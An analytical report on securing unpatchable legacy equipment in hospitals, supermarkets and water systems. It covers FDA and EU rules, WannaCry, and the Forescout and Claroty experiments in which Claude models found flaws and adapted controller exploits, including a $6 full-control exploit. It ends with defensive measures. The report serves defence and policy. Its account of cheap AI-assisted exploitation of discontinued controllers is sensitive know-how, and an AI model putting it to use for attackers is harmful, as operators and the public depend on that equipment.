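US hospitals also face little direct pressure to install patches quickly. The health department's cybersecurity performance goals include keeping an inventory of equipment and patching it promptly, but *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026), from the department's emergency preparedness office (ASPR), explains that the goals are voluntary. The FDA's 60-day period ends when the manufacturer distributes the fix, so it doesn't include the five weeks spent collecting pumps afterward.

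Hospital managers can reasonably ask whether this effort prevents any harm, because the FDA was not aware of any injuries or deaths from cybersecurity incidents involving the device flaws in its list of alerts, which runs from 2013 to January 2025. This is some evidence that attackers have had little interest in individual pumps. Criminals who want a ransom have no need to alter a dose, since they can make money by stopping the hospital from working. The lack of known injuries is weaker evidence that nobody has been hurt, because staff may blame a wrong dose on a typing error or a worn part, and few hospitals could tell afterwards that an attack had caused it.

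### Section 524B

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, gives the FDA specific cybersecurity requirements to apply to new "cyber devices". According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, a cyber device can connect to the internet, has features that could be vulnerable to attack, and includes software that the manufacturer validated, installed or authorised. The agency interprets the ability to connect to the internet broadly, and RAPS reports that it includes devices with connectors such as a USB or serial port.

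A manufacturer that applies to sell a cyber device must submit a plan for finding and handling vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including a way for outsiders to report them. It must have processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and it must make patches available. It must also provide a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components. Many older products have no such list.

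Manufacturers have to patch known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle that they can justify, but they have to patch, as soon as possible and outside that cycle, critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FDA uses the risk categories in its 2016 guidance to distinguish the two kinds of vulnerability.

In its February 2026 guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the whole route by which a patch reaches a device, including the steps the hospital handles. If they postpone a fix to a later release, they should say when that release is due and how long it will take to reach devices. They should also consider attacks on many devices at once. The agency's example is bedside monitors that all restart together when there are too few staff to watch every patient. For the same reason, a hospital could patch its monitors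 in small groups.

Section 524B does not cover most equipment now in hospitals because it applies only to devices whose manufacturers applied to the FDA on or after 29 March 2023. A pump bought in 2018 is therefore exempt, and so is a new unit bought in 2026 if the FDA authorised the model in 2020 and the manufacturer has not changed it enough to need another review. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act instead goes by the date each unit first reaches the market.

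Suppose a hospital replaces its devices at an even rate over 12 years. By December 2026, it will have bought about 31 percent of them after the March 2023 date. Even if all of those were cyber devices from new applications, the other 69 percent would still be exempt. The true exempt share is higher because many recent purchases are older models.

Section 524B can also discourage manufacturers from modernising old devices. When a manufacturer changes an old device so much that the FDA has to review it, the FDA applies the new requirements to that application. This is sensible, since otherwise manufacturers could keep old designs exempt forever, but it gives them a reason to make only small patches, or to abandon the old model and sell a new one.

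The law does not require manufacturers to provide patches for any minimum number of years. The FDA asks them to tell users when support will end, if they know, and to have a process for transferring the risk to those who keep the device. A hospital that buys a covered pump today may be unable to patch it in ten years, but it can check before buying whether the manufacturer has given an end date for support.

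### The European position

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, which are covered by the 2017 Medical Device Regulation. That regulation requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security, and to specify the minimum security measures a device needs from its surroundings. Private organisations called notified bodies, rather than a central agency, certify most medium- and high-risk devices.

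European guidance treats patches much as the FDA does. Many devices are still sold under certificates from the older EU rules, which remain usable until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk class, provided the manufacturer does not significantly change the design or purpose. The Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national authorities, advises that a security update is normally not a significant change, though a major change of operating system can be. A manufacturer that replaces an obsolete version of Windows in such a device may therefore lose the old certificate and need full certification under the 2017 regulation.

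European law puts more pressure on hospitals. Under the NIS2 directive, larger healthcare providers have to manage cyber risks, including vulnerabilities, and national authorities can fine them if they don't. But the directive sets no fixed deadline for installing a patch. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the Medical Device Regulation so that manufacturers would also have to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting.

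### How many hospital devices are vulnerable

The largest recent count is in *State of CPS Security*, a 2025 report by the security company Claroty that covers more than 2.25 million connected medical devices in 351 healthcare organisations. In 99 percent of these organisations, Claroty found at least one device with a flaw listed in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

That percentage is not very informative, because the average organisation in the sample had about 6,400 devices. If just one device in a thousand had such a flaw, and the flaws were spread at random, more than 99 percent of organisations would have at least one. The number of devices in serious danger is more useful. Claroty found that 1 percent of devices had both an insecure internet connection and a flaw used by ransomware groups, which lock victims' files until they pay. This comes to about 64 devices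 per organisation, few enough for a hospital to deal with individually. The share was 8 percent for imaging systems such as scanners.

Claroty sells products that find and protect such devices, so it gains from alarming results. Its sample contains organisations that monitor their equipment, and small hospitals that don't monitor theirs may well be worse off. Matching a device to a flaw by its model and software version can produce false alarms when the manufacturer has already dealt with the flaw in another way.

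Recent data on unsupported operating systems are more limited. Claroty reported in 2024 that 14 percent of connected medical devices ran on unsupported systems. Routine support for Windows 10 has since ended, so the share has probably risen, except where owners or manufacturers have bought extended updates. Lansweeper's figure of 23 percent for Windows 10 in health care and pharmaceuticals includes office PCs, so it does not show how many scanners are affected.

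There is little peer-reviewed research to check these counts against. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* examined 18 FDA safety alerts, of which seven were about device software, five about implants such as pacemakers, three about external devices such as infusion pumps, and two about patient monitors. One alert may concern a few hundred machines and another hundreds of thousands, so a hospital cannot use the number of alerts to work out what share of its own devices is vulnerable. Hospitals could provide much better evidence by letting independent researchers examine a random sample of their equipment.

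### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017, a ransomware program called WannaCry spread around the world by itself, using a flaw in Windows, and severely disrupted the National Health Service (NHS) in England. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for the UK Parliament, published its investigation of the attack that October.

Microsoft released a patch for supported versions of Windows on 14 March, 59 days before the attack. NHS Digital, the health service's technology agency, sent alerts in March and April telling organisations to install it. According to the auditors, every infected organisation had unpatched or unsupported Windows systems. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so the patch was available for them but had not been installed.

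Only around 5 percent of the NHS's computers and equipment still used Windows XP, the unsupported system that news reports concentrated on at the time. Microsoft released an emergency public patch for XP only after the WannaCry attack had begun. Replacing every XP machine beforehand would have been worthwhile for other reasons, but most of the machines that WannaCry infected would have been just as vulnerable.

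The WannaCry attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. It infected 34 of them. The other 46 were disrupted without infection, such as when staff shut down email and other systems as a precaution. The attack also infected 603 other organisations, nearly all of them family doctors' practices. The NHS identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at more than 19,000. In five areas, patients had to travel further for emergency care.

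The NHS found 1,220 infected pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1 percent of the total, but this count excludes machines that staff had disconnected to protect them. An uninfected scanner is also of little use if it cannot send its images to a doctor.

The damage to patients is harder to measure. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur et al., 2019), a peer-reviewed study, compared hospital activity during the attack with ordinary weeks. Infected hospitals admitted about 6 percent fewer patients a day, and the lost activity was worth £5.9 million. It found no difference in deaths, but hospital deaths over one week are a crude measure of harm and would not reveal a cancer diagnosed late because of a cancelled scan.

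In this case, failure to install an available patch did far more damage than the absence of one. The hospitals were not entirely at fault. The auditors reported that trusts could not themselves update equipment with Windows XP built in, such as MRI scanners, which suppliers generally managed and often supported poorly. But most of the infected machines were ordinary computers, which the trusts could have patched. A hospital with limited staff would do well to patch those first, since they are easier to reach and an attack on them can stop the scanners anyway.

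WannaCry offers only limited reassurance about old devices, because it exploited a flaw in Windows, a very common system, and Microsoft had already fixed that flaw. An attacker who used AI to search a single model of pump for flaws might find one that has no patch, and installing patches promptly would not protect against it.

### Project Lifeline 250

According to *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals* (Geller, 2026), the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the health department launched Project Lifeline 250, a six-month pilot for rural hospitals in South Carolina, on 26 October 2026. Technology companies will give the hospitals free services, as they already do for water utilities in a similar pilot in Texas.

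The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said the programme is meant to protect the hospitals' networks, supply backup devices after an attack so that urgent treatment can continue, and find and replace old or especially risky equipment (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina*). The backup devices are a good idea whether or not the hospitals patch their equipment, because a rural hospital may have no spares and no other hospital nearby.

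Replacement is the most ambitious aim, but the public announcements do not specify a sum of money or who will pay for new scanners or pumps. A company can give away another copy of its security software at almost no cost, but somebody has to pay full price for each new scanner. The seven companies that Starks names, including Microsoft, Cisco and Zscaler, sell software, network equipment and security services. None of them makes infusion pumps or scanners, so they can find unpatched medical devices but cannot write the missing patches.

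The pilot programme has no announced deadlines for hospitals or device manufacturers, and it does not cover rural hospitals in other states. The government has not said what will happen after six months, when hospitals that can barely afford their staff may have to start paying for subscriptions to the donated services. Bills in Congress, separate from the pilot, would also help rural hospitals.

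The South Carolina pilot's main value may be as a test. *South Carolina's rural hospitals receive free cyber support under pilot program* (Muoio, 2026) reports that the partners will also evaluate tools for use nationwide. To help with that evaluation, the organisers should publish how many legacy devices they found in each hospital, how many they patched or replaced, what this cost, and how many are still in use.

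## Judging how much AI helps an attacker against old equipment

A permanent flaw in an old controller is dangerous only if somebody can exploit it. AI may now supply some of the rare skills this takes, but attacking physical equipment involves several tasks, and AI helps with some more than others.

To do damage through such a device, an attacker has to find a flaw in it and turn the flaw into an exploit. They also have to reach the device, usually over a network, and then make it cause a chosen physical effect, such as stopping a pump or spoiling a batch. That last step takes some knowledge of the machinery and of how staff will react.

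Attackers can often skip finding flaws and writing exploits when a controller obeys any command or has an easily guessed password. When researchers announce that AI has "hacked" industrial equipment, it is therefore worth checking which of these jobs the AI did and what the researchers gave it.

### Finding flaws in networking software

The best evidence on finding flaws comes from a study that Forescout published on 12 November 2026, as Geller (2026) reports in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*. Forescout tested how well generally available AI models could find flaws in TCP/IP stacks, the kind of networking library it had examined in Project Memoria, on a limited budget. It chose ten stacks, seven of which it had studied before.

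*AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a system that researchers built around Anthropic's Claude models and existing security tools. Code scanners flagged suspicious passages, and AI agents judged whether an attacker could reach and exploit them. The system then tried to run the software and trigger each flaw, and the researchers could intervene when it went wrong.

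The system produced 362 findings, or 312 after duplicates were removed. Testing and review confirmed 99 of the 312, about 32 percent. Of the confirmed findings, 66 were new, and 52 percent of those (about 34) were rated high or critical.

The automated analysis took about 10 hours and validation about 80. The models cost roughly $1,200 to $2,300, or $12 to $23 per confirmed flaw. Sugue (2026), in *AI cuts networking flaw hunting to 90 hours*, gives an average of $2.58 per finding, but that is the $935 cost of inspecting the code divided by all 362 initial findings, including duplicates and false alarms.

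None of these figures includes people's pay. If the 80 hours of validation were all a researcher's time at $100 an hour, they would cost $8,000, several times as much as the models. The figures also exclude the work of setting up the system. The researchers had to write 32 scanning rules, prepare environments in which the software would run, and refine the agents' instructions. They based the rules on records from earlier investigations, so the 90-hour search relied on years of Forescout's work. An attacker starting from nothing would need much longer the first time, but could then use the same system on other products.

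Forescout compares the 90 hours with about nine months of manual code analysis during Project Memoria. If that means one person working full time, it is about 1,560 hours, and the AI search was about 17 times faster. If several people did the manual work, the difference was larger. However, the two projects covered different sets of stacks, and the AI search could draw on what the researchers had learned from Project Memoria.

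Sugue reports that the system rediscovered 40 percent of the flaws already known in the selected stacks. Missing the other 60 percent is a serious limitation for defenders, because a clean result would not show that a stack is safe. It matters less to an attacker, who may need only one usable flaw. The 40 percent figure may also overstate the system's ability, because the researchers drew the scanning rules from earlier flaws, possibly including some that the system then rediscovered. The 66 new flaws it found are better evidence of what it can do.

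Makers of old equipment rarely publish their source code, so an attacker usually has to analyse the compiled program. In Forescout's study, this cost roughly six times as much as analysing source code and took twice as long. The extra cost would deter hardly anyone, because even if the whole $935 had gone on analysing source code, the same work on compiled programs would have cost about $5,600.

Forescout reported 54 of the 66 new flaws to vendors and maintainers. Siemens has identified affected controllers in three of its building-automation product lines, and other companies are still investigating. But some of the flaws are in discontinued devices that no vendor will patch, so anyone who repeats the search can find flaws that will stay usable until somebody removes the devices.

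Daniel dos Santos, Forescout's vice president of research, said that AI had not eliminated the need for expert researchers but had greatly compressed their work. That seems a fair description of the results, but only for finding flaws. An attacker usually wants control, and a test that triggers a flaw may only crash the program.

### Adapting an exploit to another controller

Forescout had tested exploit writing in September 2026, in the experiment mentioned earlier that ruined a controller. Its researchers had a working exploit for one PLC made by WAGO and wanted AI to adapt it to a similar model with the same known flaw. They gave the AI the exploit, the second model's firmware and a physical controller to test on.

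The task was difficult because the AI had no source code for the controller and no debugger, a tool for watching a program as it runs. It had to work out what was happening inside the device mostly from how it crashed.

The researchers began with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they asked it to find the flaw, it pointed to a different one, which may have been previously unknown. They set that one aside. In a later session it misread the program and produced an exploit that didn't work, although its notes helped in the next session. It then crashed the controller, which confirmed the flaw but gave no control over the device.

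Getting control took much longer. The AI followed false leads and analysed irrelevant code, and several sessions reached the limit on how much text the model could handle at once. The researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.6 with a larger limit, told it to ask for help when it was unsure, and showed it where in the program the flaw was. Working with a researcher, it then found why its earlier attempts had failed.

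According to Forescout, this final stage used $535.74 worth of AI in a session of 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days. That excludes the researcher's time, the controller and the work on the original exploit. Forescout acknowledges that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI. Nobody tested this, so the experiment shows that AI can help adapt such an exploit, but not that it saves an expert time.

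Once the AI could run a harmless test program on the controller, it took only 12 minutes to write two more programs that sent simple network messages. The researchers then asked it to write a program to control the device remotely, and one of its attempts permanently damaged the controller.

How much that failure matters depends on the attacker's aim. Spies want a controller to keep working while they use it. They would need spare devices to practise on, because repeated crashes at the real site might alert the operators. A saboteur may only want the controller to stop working, so an attempt that failed on Forescout's test bench could achieve the saboteur's aim in a factory.

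Forescout thinks the greater danger is that AI will make it cheap to repeat this work for many related devices. If each new device model took as much effort as the final stage of the experiment, adapting the exploit to 20 models would cost about $10,700 in AI use and take about 171 hours. A government could easily afford this, and many criminal groups probably could too. They would still need someone who knew enough about embedded devices to correct the AI, as Forescout's researchers did.

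Better models will need less correction. The models in the experiment were weaker than Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's partners had been using since April, so the result understates what the best AI could already do in September. Forescout still expects most attackers to prefer easier methods for now, but it advises owners to stop treating "hard to exploit" as a strong reason to ignore a flaw in a controller.

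### A six-dollar exploit

*Firmware to Root in 30 Minutes* (Zaltzman, 2026) describes a far cheaper experiment that Claroty ran in October. The company had previously found three flaws in a refrigeration controller from the Danish manufacturer Danfoss. After an attack on supermarket freezers in France, it tested how quickly AI could reproduce the flaws.

Claroty used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range model, at a medium reasoning setting. The company gave the model the flaws' CVE identifiers and general types, analysis tools, and firmware that anyone could download from Danfoss's website, but not Claroty's own research. In about 28 minutes, and for about $6, the model produced an exploit that gave complete control of a controller in Claroty's laboratory.

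The AI initially reproduced two of the three flaws correctly. For the third, which let an attacker bypass the login, it confidently pursued a wrong approach until the researcher redirected it and connected it to a better analysis tool. The researcher worked for the company that had discovered the flaw, so an attacker might have taken longer to recognise the mistake, although anyone with a controller to test on would have seen that the exploit failed.

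Zaltzman says that the AI did not discover the flaws from scratch. An attacker can learn from a CVE identifier that a flaw exists, which product has it and often roughly what kind it is, which removes much of the searching.

Forescout's exploit cost $536, about 90 times as much as Claroty's, which cost $6. This is probably because the refrigeration flaws involved a login and system commands, while Forescout's AI had to control the memory of a small device that it could barely observe. Old equipment contains both kinds of flaw, so neither figure is a typical price for exploiting it.

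### The attack on French supermarkets

On the night of 11–12 October 2026, attackers remotely switched on the defrost function of refrigeration systems in hundreds of French supermarkets. The broadcaster BFMTV reported that they kept the systems defrosting continuously and set the target temperature to 50°C, according to Xinhua's *Cyberattack on refrigeration systems hits French supermarkets* (2026). *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers* (Poireault, 2026) cites a report in the newspaper *Le Monde* that they changed freezer settings at a shop near Bordeaux from −22°C to 150°C. The chains had to destroy large stocks of fresh food, and industry sources told BFMTV that the losses could reach several million euros.

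Le Monde Informatique's *Frigos de supermarchés piratés* lists at least 300 Intermarché and Netto shops among the targets, along with just under 100 Coopérative U shops, about 30 Monoprix shops and several E.Leclerc shops. *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Paris prosecutor's office later counted around 700 victims. If the losses came to €5 million, they would average about €7,000 per victim, which might not persuade an individual shop to replace its controllers.

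Danfoss made many of the affected controllers. It told the Danish news agency Ritzau that the attack had hit a "limited number" of systems, most of them older products, and that its own computer systems were unaffected (B.T.'s *Danfoss-systemer ramt i cyberangreb på franske supermarkeder* (2026)). The French authorities also named Dixell and Copeland controllers, both brands of the American company Copeland. Both manufacturers said the affected devices were mainly discontinued products that no longer received security updates.

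A year earlier, Danfoss had announced in a newsletter a strict end to support for some of its older products. It cited recent European cybersecurity legislation, under which continued support would have created a legal duty to provide security updates. A law meant to lengthen support may therefore have encouraged at least one manufacturer to end it for old products.

Vincent Strubel, the head of ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, told a Senate committee on 21 October that the attackers had used neither a zero-day nor an advanced technique. According to Le Monde Informatique, he said the controllers were directly reachable from the internet, with no firewall or separation from other networks, and that only weak passwords protected their administration pages. Some analysts had suspected that the attackers used flaws that researchers had recently published, but Strubel rejected the explanation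 that missing patches were to blame.

On this account, the attackers didn't have to find a flaw or write an exploit, and a patch would not have stopped them. Strubel testified only ten days after the attack, and prosecutors had opened an investigation that may add to or correct the explanation. But the explanation fits earlier attacks mentioned in the Danfoss newsletter, on Russian supermarkets through the company's controllers at the start of the invasion of Ukraine, and on 40 shops in Israel. Danfoss said all these shops lacked adequate protection by a firewall or a VPN, an encrypted connection for authorised users.

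The controllers were easy to reach because shops had put them online. This helped shops meet European food-safety rules, which require timestamped temperature records and an alarm if the temperature rises abnormally, and it let engineers fix problems without a visit. Claroty's researchers had earlier counted more than 2,700 exposed devices of the kind they studied, according to Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*.

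Once connected, the attackers still needed some understanding of refrigeration. Amir Preminger, Claroty's chief technology officer, told Poireault that the attack was not sophisticated, but that nobody could start a defrost by accidentally typing a wrong setting. Someone had deliberately chosen the function that would do the most damage. That takes much less knowledge than causing a chosen accident in a chemical plant, since defrosting is a normal function of the controller and most people know that frozen food spoils when it gets warm.

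No public evidence shows that the attackers used AI. A technician at the shop near Bordeaux saw several settings change every second, which suggests that a program was making the changes. A short script could do that, and programmers have written such scripts for decades.

A similar attack followed on 2 November. It affected more than 50 shops in Belgium, over a dozen in Ireland, Estonia, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and a small number in Sweden. Retailers again reported that attackers had set freezers to 50°C. Nobody has established whether the same people carried out both attacks. Katrien Eggers of Belgium's national cybersecurity centre told Martin that the centre did not know whether the attackers had used AI. Speaking of attacks in general, Eggers said the centre had seen a huge rise in vulnerabilities found and exploited with AI.

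Claroty's experiment is easy to confuse with the attack because of its timing. The experiment showed that AI could have helped someone break into one model of Danfoss controller through flaws in its software, whereas the attackers got in with weak passwords, according to Strubel.

### Evidence from other real attacks

In August 2026, US agencies issued advisory AA26-231A about attackers probing Siemens S7 controllers, a widely used family of PLCs. Forkast reported that a US advisory that month described attackers using AI to write scripts for communicating with controllers. This is more direct evidence than anything from the supermarket attacks, but the use of AI it describes is fairly modest.

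A script like this helps someone who can already connect to a controller but doesn't know its protocol. Programmers had shared free software for communicating with Siemens controllers long before AI could write it, so the attackers may have saved only a few hours. AI would save them more time on a rare controller that has no such software. Either way, the script doesn't get the attacker into a protected network or reveal what the controller operates.

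In Forescout's September experiment, experts spent days getting AI to adapt an exploit for a WAGO controller. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* presents the experiment alongside warnings about Siemens equipment. Writing a script to exchange normal messages with a Siemens controller is much easier, and reports of attackers doing that do not show that they can use AI to adapt an exploit as Forescout did.

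There is some evidence that criminals or spies have used AI to write exploits. Forescout notes that in May Google reported what it believed to be the first real attack using an AI-generated zero-day exploit. Forescout mentions this as background and does not present it as an attack on industrial equipment.

### Whether skill was ever the obstacle

People who expect AI to make old equipment much more dangerous argue that its main protection was a shortage of people with the skill to attack it. Thousands of obscure products contain flaws that nobody has looked for, and AI can now look for them with little effort. Sceptics reply that attackers have rarely needed such flaws. Even with a better exploit, attackers still have to get onto the right network and understand the process they want to disrupt.

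Both arguments are right about some equipment. The table gives invented figures for the hours an attacker might spend on three targets. It assumes AI cuts the time to find a flaw and write an exploit to a tenth, and doesn't help with the rest of the work.

| Target | Finding a flaw | Writing an exploit | Reaching the device | Causing the effect | Total without AI | Total with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
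| Freezer controller on the internet, weak password | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Freezer controller on the internet, strong password | 400 | 200 | 10 | 20 | 630 | 90 |
| Controller inside a well-guarded chemical plant | 400 | 200 | 300 | 600 | 1,500 | 960 |

In general, if finding a flaw and writing an exploit make up a share s of the work, and AI makes them k times faster, the share of the original work that remains is

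1 − s + s/k

For the chemical plant, s is 0.4, so an AI that did both jobs instantly would still leave 60 percent of the work. For the freezer controller with a strong password, s is about 0.95, so AI removes most of the work even if it is only ten times faster. AI removes none of the work for the freezer controller with a weak password.

For owners of the freezer controllers, the cheapest response to the October attack is to set a strong password. This makes an attack take 21 times longer without AI (630 hours instead of 30), but only three times longer with AI. The password is still worth setting, but it protects a discontinued controller left on the internet much less than it would have a few years ago.

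An attacker can use the same exploit on every device with the same flaw, so AI makes the biggest difference to products that were previously too rare to be worth attacking. Suppose again that finding a flaw and writing an exploit take 600 hours without AI and 60 with it. If 2,700 devices are exposed, the work without AI is about 13 minutes per device, which may already be worthwhile for an attacker. If only 20 are exposed, it is 30 hours per device without AI and three with it. The argument about scarce skill is therefore strongest for rare products. The flaws in EPICS, some of them decades old, probably survived because EPICS was too rare to justify the effort.

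A criminal has little reason to attack only 20 devices unless those devices control something valuable. Rare devices that control something valuable, such as those in a power station, are often on guarded networks and run processes that an outsider would struggle to understand. Easy-to-develop exploits are therefore most worrying for owners of rare devices that outsiders can easily reach and whose functions are obvious.

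Sceptics can cite the supermarket attacks as proof that attackers do not need AI. The attacks are much weaker support for the claim that gaining access is an obstacle, since hundreds of shops had left their controllers open to the internet. Gaining access is a serious obstacle only where owners restrict it, and thousands of owners evidently have not done so.

The need to understand the physical process also protects some sites much better than others. A chemical plant may have its own layout, wiring and safety systems, so an attacker has to steal documents or watch the plant for some time to learn how to cause a particular accident. In earlier research without AI, Forescout's team needed a lot of expertise and effort to devise an attack that could override the safety system of a movable bridge. Freezers, by contrast, work in much the same way in every shop, so an attacker who has learned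 to spoil the food in one shop can do it in hundreds.

The table may be too optimistic in assuming that AI can't help with some jobs. AI can explain a manual, interpret stolen drawings and help search for exposed devices. None of the three experiments tested whether it can plan a physical effect at an unfamiliar site, so there is little public evidence either way. If AI proved good at this, well-guarded plants would lose much of the protection their complexity now gives them.

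Experts ran all three experiments, which is another gap in the evidence. They could recognise a false lead and knew which tools to provide, and in two of the experiments they already knew the flaw. The results suggest what AI can do when an expert directs it, but most people who want to sabotage a freezer or a pump are not experts. Forescout and Claroty also sell products that protect such equipment, although both were open about the help their AI needed.

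A controlled trial would be more informative. Researchers could give beginners and experienced programmers a set of old devices in a laboratory, let half of each group use AI, and record how many people in each half completed each task and how long they took. If beginners with AI could exploit a controller but not find a way to reach it on a well-separated network, owners would know that isolation still worked against such attackers. The researchers would have to keep the exploits secret, particularly those for discontinued devices.

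## Protecting equipment that cannot be patched

An owner who can't remove a flaw can still make it harder to exploit or limit the damage an attacker can do with it. Security specialists call these measures compensating controls. Replacing the equipment or buying extended support is usually better, but many owners will need compensating controls in the meantime. They should normally begin with cheap measures that keep out the most attackers, then prepare for those who get in anyway.

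### Taking devices off the internet

In late July 2026, attackers targeted industrial equipment at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. In Braham, they disabled the computerised controls and briefly shut down the city's well and treatment plant. As in the French supermarkets, the controllers were open to anyone on the internet. Cheek (2026) explains in *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* that there was no software flaw to patch.

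An owner can disconnect a controller from the internet by removing its modem or deleting the router setting that forwards outside traffic to it. An attacker on the internet then has no direct way to reach it, even with an exploit for a flaw that nobody else knows about. The work costs little. The main drawback is that staff can no longer check the site remotely and have to drive there until the owner sets up a safer connection.

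Censys' *Turning Off the (Information) Flow* measures one such clean-up. In October 2024, Censys found 399 web-based operator screens for US water facilities on the internet. Only 95 required a login. Another 264 let any visitor see the plant's workings, and 40 let any visitor control the plant. Censys sent the list to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which worked through its regional offices and persuaded the manufacturer to help its customers. Of the 304 open screens, 24 percent were secure after nine days and 58 percent by mid-November. In May 2025, Censys found fewer than 20 still open. Some of the others may still be online behind a login, which protects them less than disconnecting them would.

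General warnings have had less certain results. When US agencies warned about attacks on Rockwell controllers in April 2026, Censys' *Iranian-Affiliated APT Targeting of Rockwell/Allen-Bradley PLCs* counted 3,891 exposed Rockwell hosts in the United States. By 30 July the count had fallen 24 percent to 2,945, according to Censys' *CISA Alert*. The fall may not reflect progress. Cheek counted 1,512 such controllers at a single point in time but 2,810 over a month, because many go offline and come back. Censys' totals also include decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and count sites with several devices more than once. Cheek estimates that between 1,600 and 2,100 US installations are reachable at any moment.

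The operator screens were easier to deal with because they all ran the same product, and their page titles usually named the owner and location. Most exposed Rockwell devices are on mobile phone networks, and no public record shows who operates them. To repeat the EPA's success with the screens for controllers, a government would probably need mobile carriers to pass warnings on to their customers.

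An assessor should scan the owner's internet addresses on several different days, because a single scan can miss a device that is temporarily offline. Contractors sometimes fit modems without telling anyone, so the assessor also has to ask them and look for aerials on site. Very old controllers need a separate search. Cheek found 41 in the United States that use an older protocol, and 34 of them were missing from the data behind the usual counts. Some owners may not think to look. Aqua Talk's *coordination with public water systems* (2025) describes a common belief that hackers have no interest in old equipment. Colorado's water regulator had just contacted four water systems about exposed control units of a type that many utilities installed in the 1990s.

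### Restricting remote access

Few utilities can do without remote access, but they can make it safer with a gateway, a device that connects people to the plant only after they log in, ideally with a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. After the Minnesota attacks, CISA advised water utilities to route all remote access through a gateway or VPN, change default passwords, and accept connections only from known machines such as engineering laptops.

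A gateway also makes controllers harder to reach, although an attacker with a stolen login can still get through. As an edge device, the gateway is a likely target, but the owner can choose a supported model and patch it promptly, which is impossible for the controllers behind it. Patching one gateway is also much less work than patching dozens of controllers would be.

Securing remote access mostly takes staff time, because someone has to keep the list of accounts up to date. Access tends to become unsafe gradually, as contractors share passwords or keep their accounts after the contract ends. An assessor can pick a few people who have left and check whether their logins still work. The assessor should also check whether the modem's settings page is open to the internet, because a password on the controller doesn't protect the modem.

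### Dividing the network

Segmentation divides a network so that a break-in on one part doesn't give access to the rest. Many intruders get in through the office, for example after someone opens a malicious email, so a firewall between the office and the plant blocks every connection that isn't on an approved list. Lee (2026), in *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities*, points out that industrial equipment often communicates with only a handful of machines, so the list can be short.

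This is usually the most expensive network measure. Engineers have to trace each connection, buy new equipment and rewire the plant during a shutdown, and if they overlook a connection, something may stop working. The protection also weakens as staff add exceptions. Some owners try to cut the plant off completely, which is called an air gap. Lee warns that staff and contractors often bridge these gaps to save time, and that a temporary link for transferring data can stay for years. Even a data diode, hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, does not help if someone installs another connection around it.

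The owner can go further and restrict which commands may cross the firewall. A records server, for example, needs to read the water level but not to switch on a pump. A firewall that can decode the industrial protocol lets the reading through and blocks the pump command. This is especially useful for a controller that accepts commands from any machine, because the firewall adds a check that the controller lacks. The restriction fails if an attacker takes over a machine that is allowed to send commands, such as the operator screen. It can also be dangerous if the list of allowed commands omits one that staff need only in an emergency. Owners should therefore record traffic for some weeks before blocking anything, including a storm or another unusual period if possible.

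Lee's advice is reasonable, but Lee gives no test results and works for Cisco, which sells firewalls. An owner can get better evidence by hiring people to attack the network. The testers start with an ordinary office account and try to reach a spare controller, since probing one in use could crash it. The useful results are how long they took, which connection they used and whether anyone noticed.

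Staff should also compare the program on each controller with a saved copy, in case an intruder gets past the firewall. In July, US agencies updated *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) with guidance on detecting malicious changes to reusable pieces of controller code.

### Filtering known attacks

"Virtual patching" means placing a filter in front of a vulnerable device to block attempts to exploit it. The filter compares incoming traffic with descriptions of known attacks, called signatures, and drops anything that matches. Operators don't have to restart the device or change its software. Virtual patching is useful when a flaw is publicly known and the real patch has to wait for the next shutdown.

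A signature-based filter does little against an unknown flaw, because someone must know about the flaw to write a signature for it. AI makes this worse, because an attacker who repeated Forescout's cheap search of networking software would not publish the results. Isolation can still protect against unknown flaws, because the firewall blocks a forbidden connection whatever the message contains. Filters are equally poor at stopping an attacker who sends ordinary commands. Cheek notes that the Minnesota attacks involved no exploit that a filter could have matched.

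A filter needs a subscription and regular updates, and a bad signature can block legitimate traffic. The assessor should list the known flaws in the owner's controllers and check how many the signatures cover. Signatures may cover very few of the flaws in obscure or discontinued products.

In Federal News Network's *AI is about to overwhelm cyber defenses for one simple reason*, Doug Britton of the security company RunSafe suggests making whole classes of flaw harder to exploit. Roughly 70 percent of the flaws Microsoft assigns a CVE each year are memory-safety errors, mistakes in how a program reads and writes its memory. A defence against all such errors would also work against unknown ones. But these defences normally have to be built into the device's own software, so an owner who can't install a patch usually can't install them either. Britton's company has a commercial interest in the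 idea, and the article gives no measurements of how well it works.

### Physical limits

A float switch wired directly into a pump's power supply can shut the pump off when the water in a tank gets too high, and no command to the PLC can override it. A chlorine pump can be too small to deliver a dangerous dose even at full speed. Limits like these make it harder for an attacker to cause serious damage, even after taking complete control of the PLC. They work whether or not anyone knows about the flaw the attacker used, and they also protect against operators' mistakes. But a digital safety controller runs software, which an attacker may be able to change.

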